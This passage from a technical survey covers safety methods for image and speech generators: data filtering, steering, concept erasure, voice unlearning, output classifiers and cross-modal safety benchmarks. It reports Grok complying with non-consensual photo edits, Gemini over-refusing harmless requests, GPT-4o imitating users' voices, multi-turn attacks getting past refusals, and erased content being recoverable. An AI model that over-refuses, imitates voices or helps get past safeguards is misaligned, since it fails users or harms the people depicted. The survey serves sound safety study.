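*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2. Staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled pictures that the classifier was likely to get wrong, and these labels were used to improve it. OpenAI set the classifier to miss as little unwanted content as possible, despite many false alarms, because it reasoned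 that teaching a generator something later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained an earlier generator, GLIDE, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but it also sometimes produced fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already tended to show men, and the filtered version showed men almost exclusively.

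The captions suggested a cause, because filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in them and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifier may also have been biased. The overall shift was still modest. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up about 48% of the remaining mentions. Either the losses were concentrated in certain kinds of picture, or the generator exaggerated a small imbalance.

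OpenAI corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave image $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of the remaining images. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the balance. OpenAI kept the second classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned to recognise exactly what the filters removed.

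With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. The retrained generator also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. But reweighting works only with images that passed the filter, so it can't help if the filter removes every picture of breastfeeding.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

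The company also removed near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the dataset, because early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. A search over 50,000 prompts then found no copied images, and human raters slightly preferred the generator trained on the smaller set.

Filtering takes a lot of computing if the developer finds the problem after training, because the model has to be trained again. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit images from the data, took 150,000 hours on graphics processors. Gandikota and colleagues ran it on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the test set on which AlignGuard did well, and a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the images. Version 1.4, trained without that filtering, had produced 796 such images. The two versions differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. The images that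 still showed exposed body parts fit Friedrich and colleagues' finding that a generator trained on filtered images can still produce unsafe ones.

### Steering away from a concept while sampling

Diffusion generators usually follow their prompts through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the picture twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction for a list of unwanted things, such as "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty". The sampler moves towards the prompt and away from the list:

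$$\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon(z_t) + s_g\big(\varepsilon(z_t, c_p) - \varepsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\varepsilon(z_t, c_S) - \varepsilon(z_t)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture in compressed form, $c_p$ is the prompt, $c_S$ is the list of unwanted content and $s_g$ sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the compressed picture. It is zero where the prompt does not seem to be moving the picture towards the unwanted content, and elsewhere it rises with the strength of the safety setting, up to 1.

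Suppose the generator predicts 0.02 for one of those numbers with no prompt, 0.06 with the user's prompt and 0.08 with the unwanted list, and that $s_g$ is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.02 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 0.32. If $\mu$ is 1, the safety term subtracts 0.06 inside the bracket, which gives 0.02 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.06), or −0.13. The sampler then moves in the opposite direction at that point, but it follows the prompt as usual where $\mu$ is zero.

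The milder settings apply the correction only after several steps, so that the composition is already in place and only details change. The strongest setting applies it from the first step.

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P to test the method. They used 26 search phrases related to seven categories of inappropriate content to collect prompts that people had typed for Stable Diffusion. A standard toxic-text detector flagged only 1.5% of these prompts, so blocking bad words would have achieved little. Two image classifiers then checked ten pictures for each prompt.

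| Setting | Images classed as inappropriate | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The 9% measured at the maximum setting is roughly the rate at which the classifiers flag harmless pictures, so the true figure may be much lower. The distance got steadily worse, but people who compared the pictures rated the steered ones equal or better in quality about 63% of the time at every setting. That figure counts ties in favour of steering, so people may have seen no difference.

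The method relies on the generator having learned what the unwanted content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's approach. Their test suggests that the conflict is mild, since adding their steering to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, worked better than filtering or steering alone.

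Steering makes unwanted content less likely but sets no limit on it. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, tried to impose one. After each denoising step, their sampler replaces the unfinished output $x$ with the nearest one that satisfies a rule:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \arg\min_{y} D(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(y) \le \tau,$$

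where $D$ measures the size of the change, $g$ is the quantity to control and $\tau$ is the limit. For molecules, they defined "non-toxic" as free of five chemical structures that a program can look up, and none of the generated molecules contained any of them.

Toxicity has no formula, so for text they trained a language model to score it and used the score as $g$. At the strictest limit, 32.1% of the original text generator's outputs were too toxic, compared with none after the correction. Average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text, rose from 46.7 to 61.6, which suggests some loss of fluency.

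That zero means only that every sentence satisfied the classifier, so an insult that the classifier scores as harmless would pass. The mathematical guarantee is even narrower. The proof covers only convex sets of permitted outputs, in which any blend of two permitted outputs is also permitted, and a learned toxicity score is not guaranteed to produce such a set. The same method could in principle keep a contempt score for the tutor's voice below a limit, but that would first require a classifier that detects contempt reliably.

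### Editing the weights

Concept erasure means editing a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only a short description, such as "nudity", and no pictures. A frozen copy of the generator acts as the teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \big(\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c, t) - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)]\big)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

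where $c$ is the concept, $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's noise prediction, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the edited generator's and $\eta$ sets the strength. The term in square brackets is what the concept adds to the prediction, and the edited generator learns to do the reverse. With the numbers from the steering example, the frozen copy predicts 0.02 without the concept and 0.08 with it. At $\eta = 1$ the new target is −0.04.

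The effect depends on which weights the developer edits. Editing only the layers that read the prompt removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. Editing the other layers removes his style whether or not the prompt names him, but also affects painters who resemble him. The team edited these other layers to remove nudity, because many prompts that produce nude images never mention it.

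On I2P, the edit reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It took 1,000 small training updates instead of a new training run. Stronger edits removed more nudity but damaged pictures of ordinary objects. The team measured this damage with a program that names the object in a picture.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Drop in correctly recognised objects |
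|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The strongest edit removes 9 points more nudity than the weakest but does nearly five times as much damage. The usual quality measure, Fréchet inception distance, would not have revealed the damage at the weakest setting, because it improved from 14.50 to 13.68.

Erasing whole objects was less precise. Across ten kinds of object, recognition of the erased one fell from 78% to 13% on average, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. When the team erased churches, the recognition program still found a church in 54% of the pictures. The generator had sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building. *CRCE* (2025) criticises the method for removing a concept without accounting for related or unrelated ones.

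More recent work includes harmless content in the objective. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement method described earlier, with two rewards. The first is higher for pictures that a nudity detector classifies as safe and that match a version of the prompt with the nudity removed. The second applies to unrelated prompts and is higher for pictures that match them and stay close to reference images. Training uses the second reward more when erasure is going well and less when it gets worse.

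| Generator | Exposed body parts on I2P | Fréchet inception distance | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell, original | 602 | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell, edited | 53 | 21.27 | 32.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 743 | 34.86 | 33.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, edited | 29 | 56.38 | 28.35 |

On FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer flow-matching generator, the edit removed most of the detections with no measurable loss of quality. Erased Stable Diffusion, which the researchers also tried on FLUX, only reduced the number of detections to 419. But the new method seriously damaged the older, smaller generator. The damage also grows with the number of concepts erased. After the researchers erased one kind of object from FLUX, the program recognised the others 97.5% as often as before, and this fell to 71.3% after they erased five.

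The totals are a rough measure of nudity, because 389 of the 602 original detections were armpits, bellies or feet. The fall in detections of female breasts, from 188 to 13, is more informative. Detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, but Gandikota and colleagues had already found that this detector often raises false alarms for that category. In the method's favour, a different detector supplied the reward, so the generator had not simply learned to avoid triggering the one that counted the results.

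Generators that predict tokens need a different version of the loss, as *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) explains. The loss compares a prediction made with the concept to one made without it, and each prediction depends on all the tokens the generator has already produced. If the two predictions are based on different pictures, the comparison mixes the effect of the concept with every other difference between those pictures. An earlier method compared predictions this way and spoiled the generator's pictures before it had removed the concept.

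Obliviate computes both predictions from the same unfinished picture and trains on every token of the picture at once. Many different tokens would look equally good at most points, so the generator learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens instead of a single target token. On a demanding set of test prompts, the share of pictures with explicit content fell from 91.6% to 3.2% for Liquid, one of three generators the team edited. Many speech generators also predict tokens, so a similar loss may work for sound, but the team tested only images.

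### Making a generator forget a voice

For speech, researchers have mostly worked on removing a model's ability to copy a particular person's voice. Voice-cloning generators can copy a speaker from a few seconds of audio, and some people do not want their voices copied.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting a person's recordings and retraining did little to stop VoiceBox, a flow-matching speech generator, from copying that person's voice. Such a generator can copy voices that were not in its training data, so it can still copy one whose recordings have been removed.

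When VoiceBox is given a text but no voice sample, it generates speech in a random voice. The paper's own method uses a frozen copy of the model to generate speech this way, then trains the edited model to produce the same output when given a sample from a person it should forget. Because the voice differs each time, the edited model does not learn a single replacement voice that somebody could trace back to that person. For everyone else, training continues as usual.

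| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without their recordings | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Edited | 0.169 | 0.631 |

A similarity of 0.169 is about what recordings of two different people score. Listeners agreed that the voices no longer matched, though they found speech generated from the forgotten speakers' samples somewhat worse in quality than before. The method also worked on a person who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

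*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied the same method to another generator, F5-TTS, and got much weaker results. Similarity to the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and similarity to other speakers also fell, from 0.678 to 0.549. The experiment used the original team's code, but a method can need careful tuning for a new generator, so these results may understate what the method can do.

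Their alternative, TruS, steers the generator while it speaks and needs no training. It compares the generator's internal activity for the protected person with the average for 30 other speakers, and takes the difference as the direction $S$ of that person's identity. It then removes most of that direction from the activity $X$ at selected layers and steps:

$$\bar X = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S.$$

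With $S$ of length 1, setting $\alpha = 1$ would remove the component exactly. The team used 1.2, which takes the component slightly past zero. Similarity fell to 0.477 for speakers in the training data. For speakers outside it, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488 and the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. On acted emotional speech, the match with the original emotion hardly changed, at 0.723 compared with 0.732. Identity and emotion are therefore at least partly separable inside this generator, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a tone and keep the voice. But a similarity of 0.48 is still far above the level for two strangers, and the developer has to keep a list of the people to protect.

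A voice is also easier to remove than contempt, because one recording is enough to show the generator whose voice to avoid, and a verification network can check the result. Kim and colleagues do not resolve what to do when people sound alike. Protecting one person's voice could prevent another, who may depend on a synthetic voice, from using their own.

### Unwanted by whom?

Someone has to decide what each of these methods should remove, and for much content the right decision depends on who is using the generator. Schramowski and colleagues contrast a professional artist with a four-year-old. The weakest setting of their method may leave nudity in an oil painting, which suits the artist but not the child. A medical publisher also needs accurate pictures of naked bodies.

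A developer can choose a different steering strength for each product, but filtering the training data or editing the weights affects every user in the same way. Filtering and editing are therefore better suited to content that no use could justify, such as images of child sexual abuse, than to nudity in general. Norms also change, and Lamba and colleagues list keeping generators in line with them as one of the field's open problems.

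Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get around their edit even with full access to the weights, but later tests found that erased content can often be recovered. Erasure is still worth doing for a developer who publishes weights, because ordinary prompts then produce much less of the unwanted content. But it does not justify publishing a generator that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

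In speech, even contempt has legitimate uses. The tutoring app should never sound contemptuous, but an audiobook narrator has to when the villain speaks. If both products run on the same generator, erasing contempt from its weights would protect the child using the tutoring app, but the narrator could no longer voice the villain properly.

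## Checking outputs in the product around the model

The tutoring company and the audiobook publisher can share one generator if each checks the speech before playing it. The tutoring app would block a contemptuous reading, while the publisher would allow one for a villain. The usual tool is an output classifier, a separate model that checks generated content before or while the user receives it. Most products also check the request, since stopping a bad request early avoids having to catch the result.

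A developer can change such a check without retraining the generator. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that testers asked the image generator for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert found a few of the results accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI then wrote a biological-safety policy for images and had a separate model apply it to all the generator's inputs and outputs.

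An outside check can also cover the whole exchange. For example, the instruction "Make this more realistic" is harmless on its own, but not when the user attaches a cartoon of a classmate being beaten. The checker is also a different model with its own training, so a user who finds wording that gets past the generator's training still has to get past the checker.

### An image request from prompt to picture

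OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes what happens when a user uploads a photo to ChatGPT and asks for a change. A language model first checks the request against the content policy and can refuse it. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and the photo, separately and together, and stops the process if they break a rule. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark, which helps people identify the picture as AI-generated later but doesn't prevent misuse.

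For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how many policy-violating images each check would have caught. It wrote prompts designed to produce such images and ran them through the generator. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images were violations. The test covered the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image. Violations were so rare in thinking mode that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough of them.

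| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 violations that the image check missed, so it was worth having both. Their mistakes overlapped a little. The prompt check caught 77% of all violations but only 69% of those that the image check missed. If the mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 images would have escaped both checks instead of 27.

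Users would have seen a violating image about equally often in both modes, 0.84% of the time in thinking mode and 0.87% in instant mode, even though the checks caught a much smaller share of violations in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so far fewer violations reached the checks, and those that did were probably less obvious. A catch rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the checker, and a team that compared only catch rates would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was more dangerous.

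The September card compares two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on another set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst's users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare's for 1.41% and Images 2.0's for 1.64%. None of the differences in this rate was statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly twice what OpenAI reported in April, so rates from different tests aren't comparable even for the same product. Because every prompt was an attempt to get a prohibited image, the rates don't measure how often ordinary users see one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate card for Images 2.6, which came out in November, so these results describe an earlier version.

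The results for Sunburst differ a good deal between kinds of content:

| Kind of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

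Blocking provided nearly all of the protection against sexual prompts, whereas the generator usually produced something harmless in response to hateful ones. Assuming every block was correct, the checks stopped more than 99% of the sexual violations but only about 78% of those involving wrongdoing, probably because nudity is visible in a picture but how someone could use a diagram is not.

Small samples make some of the apparent progress hard to interpret. For extremist content, the rate of unsafe images fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both newer versions. The percentages in that category are consistent with a test of as few as 39 prompts, in which case the drop would reflect a single unsafe image.

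### Checking speech while someone is listening

An image product can hold a picture back until the checks have finished, but a voice product has much less time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered spoken questions in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, on rare occasions in testing, the model began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI responded by restricting the product to preset voices made with voice actors. It used those voices as the target outputs in training, and it ran a classifier during each reply that cut the reply off if the voice didn't match the chosen preset.

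| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier caught every meaningful departure in OpenAI's test. About one flag in 25 was a false alarm in English, and one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

This result is impressive, but the task is unusually well defined because the classifier can compare the output with a recording of the correct voice. OpenAI had no such reference for tone. To catch harmful content, it transcribed the conversation and ran its existing text moderation model on the transcript. The tutor's kind and contemptuous recordings have the same speaker and the same words, so both would pass the voice check and the transcript check.

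Companies that build on other people's models face the same gap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that accepts text and images but not audio. Only six of its 13 categories apply to images, and the rest, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. A tutoring company that relied on this model would have to send it transcripts, so the model could not check how the tutor sounded.

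GPT-Live, a family of voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both sides of the conversation as it happens. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. Having this range of responses is better than only being able to end the call, because a sudden disconnection could do more harm to the helpline caller who has lost a job and is in tears than the sentence that set off the check. The card reports scores for how safely the models respond, but no catch rate or false-alarm rate for these interventions.

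The rule about voices has become more complicated. In September, OpenAI began offering custom voices to developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*), so a check for departures now has to account for which voice each customer has permission to use.

Even a perfect judge of tone would have a timing problem, because a listener may hear the start of a sentence before its meaning is clear. Suppose that a fault becomes recognisable $t$ seconds into a reply, the checker takes $c$ seconds to react, and the product delays playback by $b$ seconds. If the generator produces speech at the speed of playback, the listener hears

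$$\max(0,\; t + c - b)$$

seconds before the reply stops. The tutor's sentence lasts two seconds. The contempt might become clear only after 1.6 seconds, when a flat "well" follows the drawn-out "really". With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a delay of 0.3, the child hears 1.5 seconds of the sentence, or three quarters of it. To protect the child completely, the app would have to wait 1.8 seconds before every reply, more than five times GPT-4o's average response time.

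A generator that produces speech faster than people listen gives the checker more time before playback. That helps less in a conversation where the model has to react to the listener, since it can't prepare very far ahead. The checker could also act sooner, on less evidence, but one that interrupts after three words will stop many harmless sentences, such as "I could kill for a coffee".

### Rare violations and false alarms

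When violations are rare, even a checker with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 outputs violate the policy, a checker that catches 95% of violations will flag 95 of them correctly. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 outputs, it will raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong.

The share of flags that are correct, or precision, is

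$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that violate the policy, $r$ is the share of violations the checker catches and $f$ is the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. In this example the precision is 8.7%. For even half the flags to be correct, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. On a test set in which half the items are violations, however, the same checker would have a precision of 99%.

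The precision of GPT-4o's voice classifier is ambiguous in the same way. If half of OpenAI's test conversations contained a departure from the preset voice, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the conversations without one. At that rate, if only one conversation in 1,000 contained a real departure, about 98% of the disconnections would be mistakes. OpenAI did not report what share of the test conversations contained a departure, so the classifier may have done far better. For its classifier of child sexual abuse images, OpenAI (2026) evaluates performance in live use separately from test data, and includes a section on interpreting precision in live use.

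Small error rates also produce many mistakes when the volume is high. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week. OpenAI's real error rates on ordinary requests are not public, but at the rates in the example, its checks would block about 40 million acceptable images a week and let 200,000 violations through.

One remedy is to send only the flagged outputs to a second, slower check. If the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 10 of the 999 false ones. Nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct, though the system misses ten violations instead of five. In practice the gain would be smaller, since two checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, as the Images 2.0 test showed.

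OpenAI's image safeguards combine their checks the other way round and block a picture if any check flags it. This catches more violations, but the false alarms also add up. Two checks that each wrongly flag a different 1% of acceptable outputs would together produce nearly 2,000 false alarms in the example.

### The rule behind the filter

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of real people. Many requests were to put women into bikinis or underwear without their consent, and some of the photos were of children. Grok often complied in public replies. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying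 users. It also said it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

Even a perfect nudity detector would not have prevented this if the policy allowed bikinis. The later restriction addressed the actual complaint, which was about what users were doing to real people. A picture of an invented person in the same bikini could still be acceptable. Part of the rule depends on local law, so a filter has to block some pictures in one country and allow them in another. The tests of image safeguards described above measure only how accurately a filter applies its rule, not how good the rule is.

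OpenAI had been more cautious with its video generator. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, at launch the company restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing realistic people. Such restrictions prevent much of the abuse seen on X, but they also make it harder for someone to animate an old photo of their grandparents.

### Blocking too much

*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, September 2026) collected complaints about an August update to Google's Gemini app. Users said the app had begun to refuse harmless fiction, and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The article also cites a tester who argued earlier in September that Gemini's filters blocked innocent creative work while missing explicit images. The site exists to document AI's failings, and a collection of complaints can't show how common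 a fault is. But the same filter can have both faults if it reacts to individual words, because it will block a crime story that mentions a knife and allow an obscene request in polite language.

Outsiders can't easily investigate a mistaken block because they never see the picture. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes requesting six images through the API, with moderation at its lenient setting, and receiving only an error. The same request always worked in ChatGPT. The developer could not tell whether the generator had made six bad pictures or the filter was stricter for developers than for ChatGPT's users.

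OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't show how common such mistakes are. All of the prompts were adversarial, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored a perfect 0% for unsafe images shown. To measure over-blocking, a developer also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for an anatomy diagram or a swimming pool scene.

How much over-blocking to accept depends on what each mistake costs. Let $H$ be the cost of letting a violation through and $B$ the cost of blocking something acceptable. If the checker's probabilities are accurate, the developer should block an output when the probability of a violation is above

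$$p^* = \frac{B}{B + H}.$$

If one contemptuous sentence to a child is 20 times as bad as one needlessly blocked sentence, the tutoring app should block any sentence with a probability of contempt above 1/21, or about 5%. Most of the sentences blocked near that threshold would be kind, and the app would need a safe replacement ready, such as a recorded "Well done". An audiobook publisher who considers the two mistakes equally bad should set the threshold at 50%.

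### Models that people run themselves

xAI could change its rule within weeks because Grok runs on computers under the company's control. The developer of a downloadable generator has no such control over copies that people already have, and as the first Stable Diffusion release showed, users can switch off a filter that comes with the code.

Developers can also publish checkers for download. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight models that classify content against a policy the user supplies. A company that builds a tutoring app on a downloaded speech generator could run such a model on the text of each request and reply, but would need something else to judge the tone of voice. The company has good commercial reasons to add these checks, whereas a person who downloads an image generator to make fake nude images of a classmate will leave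 the checker out.

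## Does safety learned on text carry over to speech?

Developers rely on safety work done for text when they check a voice product by its transcripts, or when they train a language model to refuse harmful typed requests and then let people talk to it. There is good reason to hope that this work carries over to speech. GPT-4o handles text, images and audio in a single neural network, so training it to refuse a typed request changes the same weights that process a spoken one. If the network represents the typed and spoken versions of a request similarly, it should refuse both.

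A recording contains things that a typed request does not, such as signs of the speaker's age, mood and surroundings. A spoken reply can also do harm through its sound, and text training has no examples of either.

Whether safety carries over from text to speech involves three questions. The first is whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same request spoken aloud. The second is whether listeners prefer the same answers as readers, which would let developers reuse preference labels collected on text. The third is whether a transcript is enough to judge a spoken reply. A yes to one is weak evidence for the others, and the success of DPO and similar algorithms on speech tokens doesn't answer any of them.

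### Refusing a spoken request

In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's behaviour in text and audio. It had a speech engine read its existing text safety tests aloud, played the recordings to the model, and ran its usual text classifier on transcripts of the spoken replies.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests the model did not refuse | 81% | 82% |

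OpenAI concluded that its text training against harmful output had carried over to audio, and the table mostly supports this. The second row shows that the model didn't stay safe by refusing nearly everything it heard. However, unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%, which could easily be chance if the test had a few hundred prompts but would be a real difference if it had several thousand.

The comparison can't show how much of the model's safety in speech came from text training, because OpenAI had also given GPT-4o safety training on audio. The prompts were also unusually clean, and OpenAI noted that tests with synthetic speech might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Its testers had anecdotal evidence that the model became less safe when the recording was poor, noisy or full of echoes, or when somebody interrupted the model.

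Later tests by other researchers partly support OpenAI's conclusion. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models still refused most explicitly harmful requests when the requests moved from text to audio, and the Gemini models refused even more of them. Attempts to get around the refusals worked in both text and audio, especially when spread over several turns. Gemini 3 Flash recognised most of the single-turn attacks in English as unsafe but refused few of them, so mishearing was not the problem.

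*RedVox* (2026) tested speech models in several languages, with less reassuring results. Between 10% and 44% of replies to spoken requests were unsafe or controversial, and speech had the highest rates of the three kinds of input tested. The researchers also gave models the same typed request with and without meaningless audio (noise or silence). This comparison is more useful because the spoken requests may have differed from the typed ones in more than modality. In open models, adding the audio produced more harmful replies, up to 20% more for Voxtral.

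Silence can't change what a request means, so if it changes the answer, the model must have learned to refuse partly based on the form harmful requests usually took in training. That weakens the argument from shared weights, at least for these models. The same network can represent two requests differently enough for the refusal to fail.

The speaker's voice also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models with requests that seem dangerous but are not, varying the delivery while keeping the words fixed. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often. Emotion had a smaller effect, with Gemini refusing between 65.8% and 68.5% of the requests across neutral, fearful and happy voices.

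OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for this kind of variation with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, and found no overall difference in safety behaviour. Both findings can be right, since *AOR-Bench* found the effects differ a great deal between models. An average such as GPT-4o's 82% can also hide a difference between groups of speakers, so developers need to report results by type of voice as well as overall.

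### GPT-Live's two sets of prompts

OpenAI published newer results in July 2026 with the GPT-Live voice models. It compared them with their predecessors, the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, on two sets of difficult prompts.

For the synthetic set, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate text that targeted particular rules, borderline cases and rare situations, then converted the text to speech. The other set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details and built each category around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not yet responded ideally. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and each cell gives the predecessor's score and then the score of GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two new models.

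| Category | Synthetic prompts | Real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.82 |

The synthetic set also covered hate, where the score rose from 0.87 to 1.00, and gore, where it rose from 0.61 to 0.97.

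GPT-Live-1 was better in every category of synthetic prompt. With real users' prompts it was much better on illicit behaviour and self-harm, no better on mental health, and scored worse on emotional reliance (a user's growing dependence on the model). That last drop was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the large improvement seen on synthetic prompts.

According to OpenAI, strong results on synthetic tests show that safety training works on clear, deliberately constructed risks, but they may not predict how the model behaves in real use. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer, and the failures tend to be subtler and less severe. This fits the pattern in the table. A request for help with a crime is usually easy to recognise, whereas dependence builds up over a long conversation in which no single sentence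 need break a rule.

The way OpenAI chose the prompts also favours the new models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, independently of each other. If a test contains only prompts that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's sets were much less extreme, since the old model still scored 0.96 on some categories, but the selection may explain part of the improvement. The selection should also have helped GPT-Live-1 on emotional reliance, which makes the lack of progress there more worrying.

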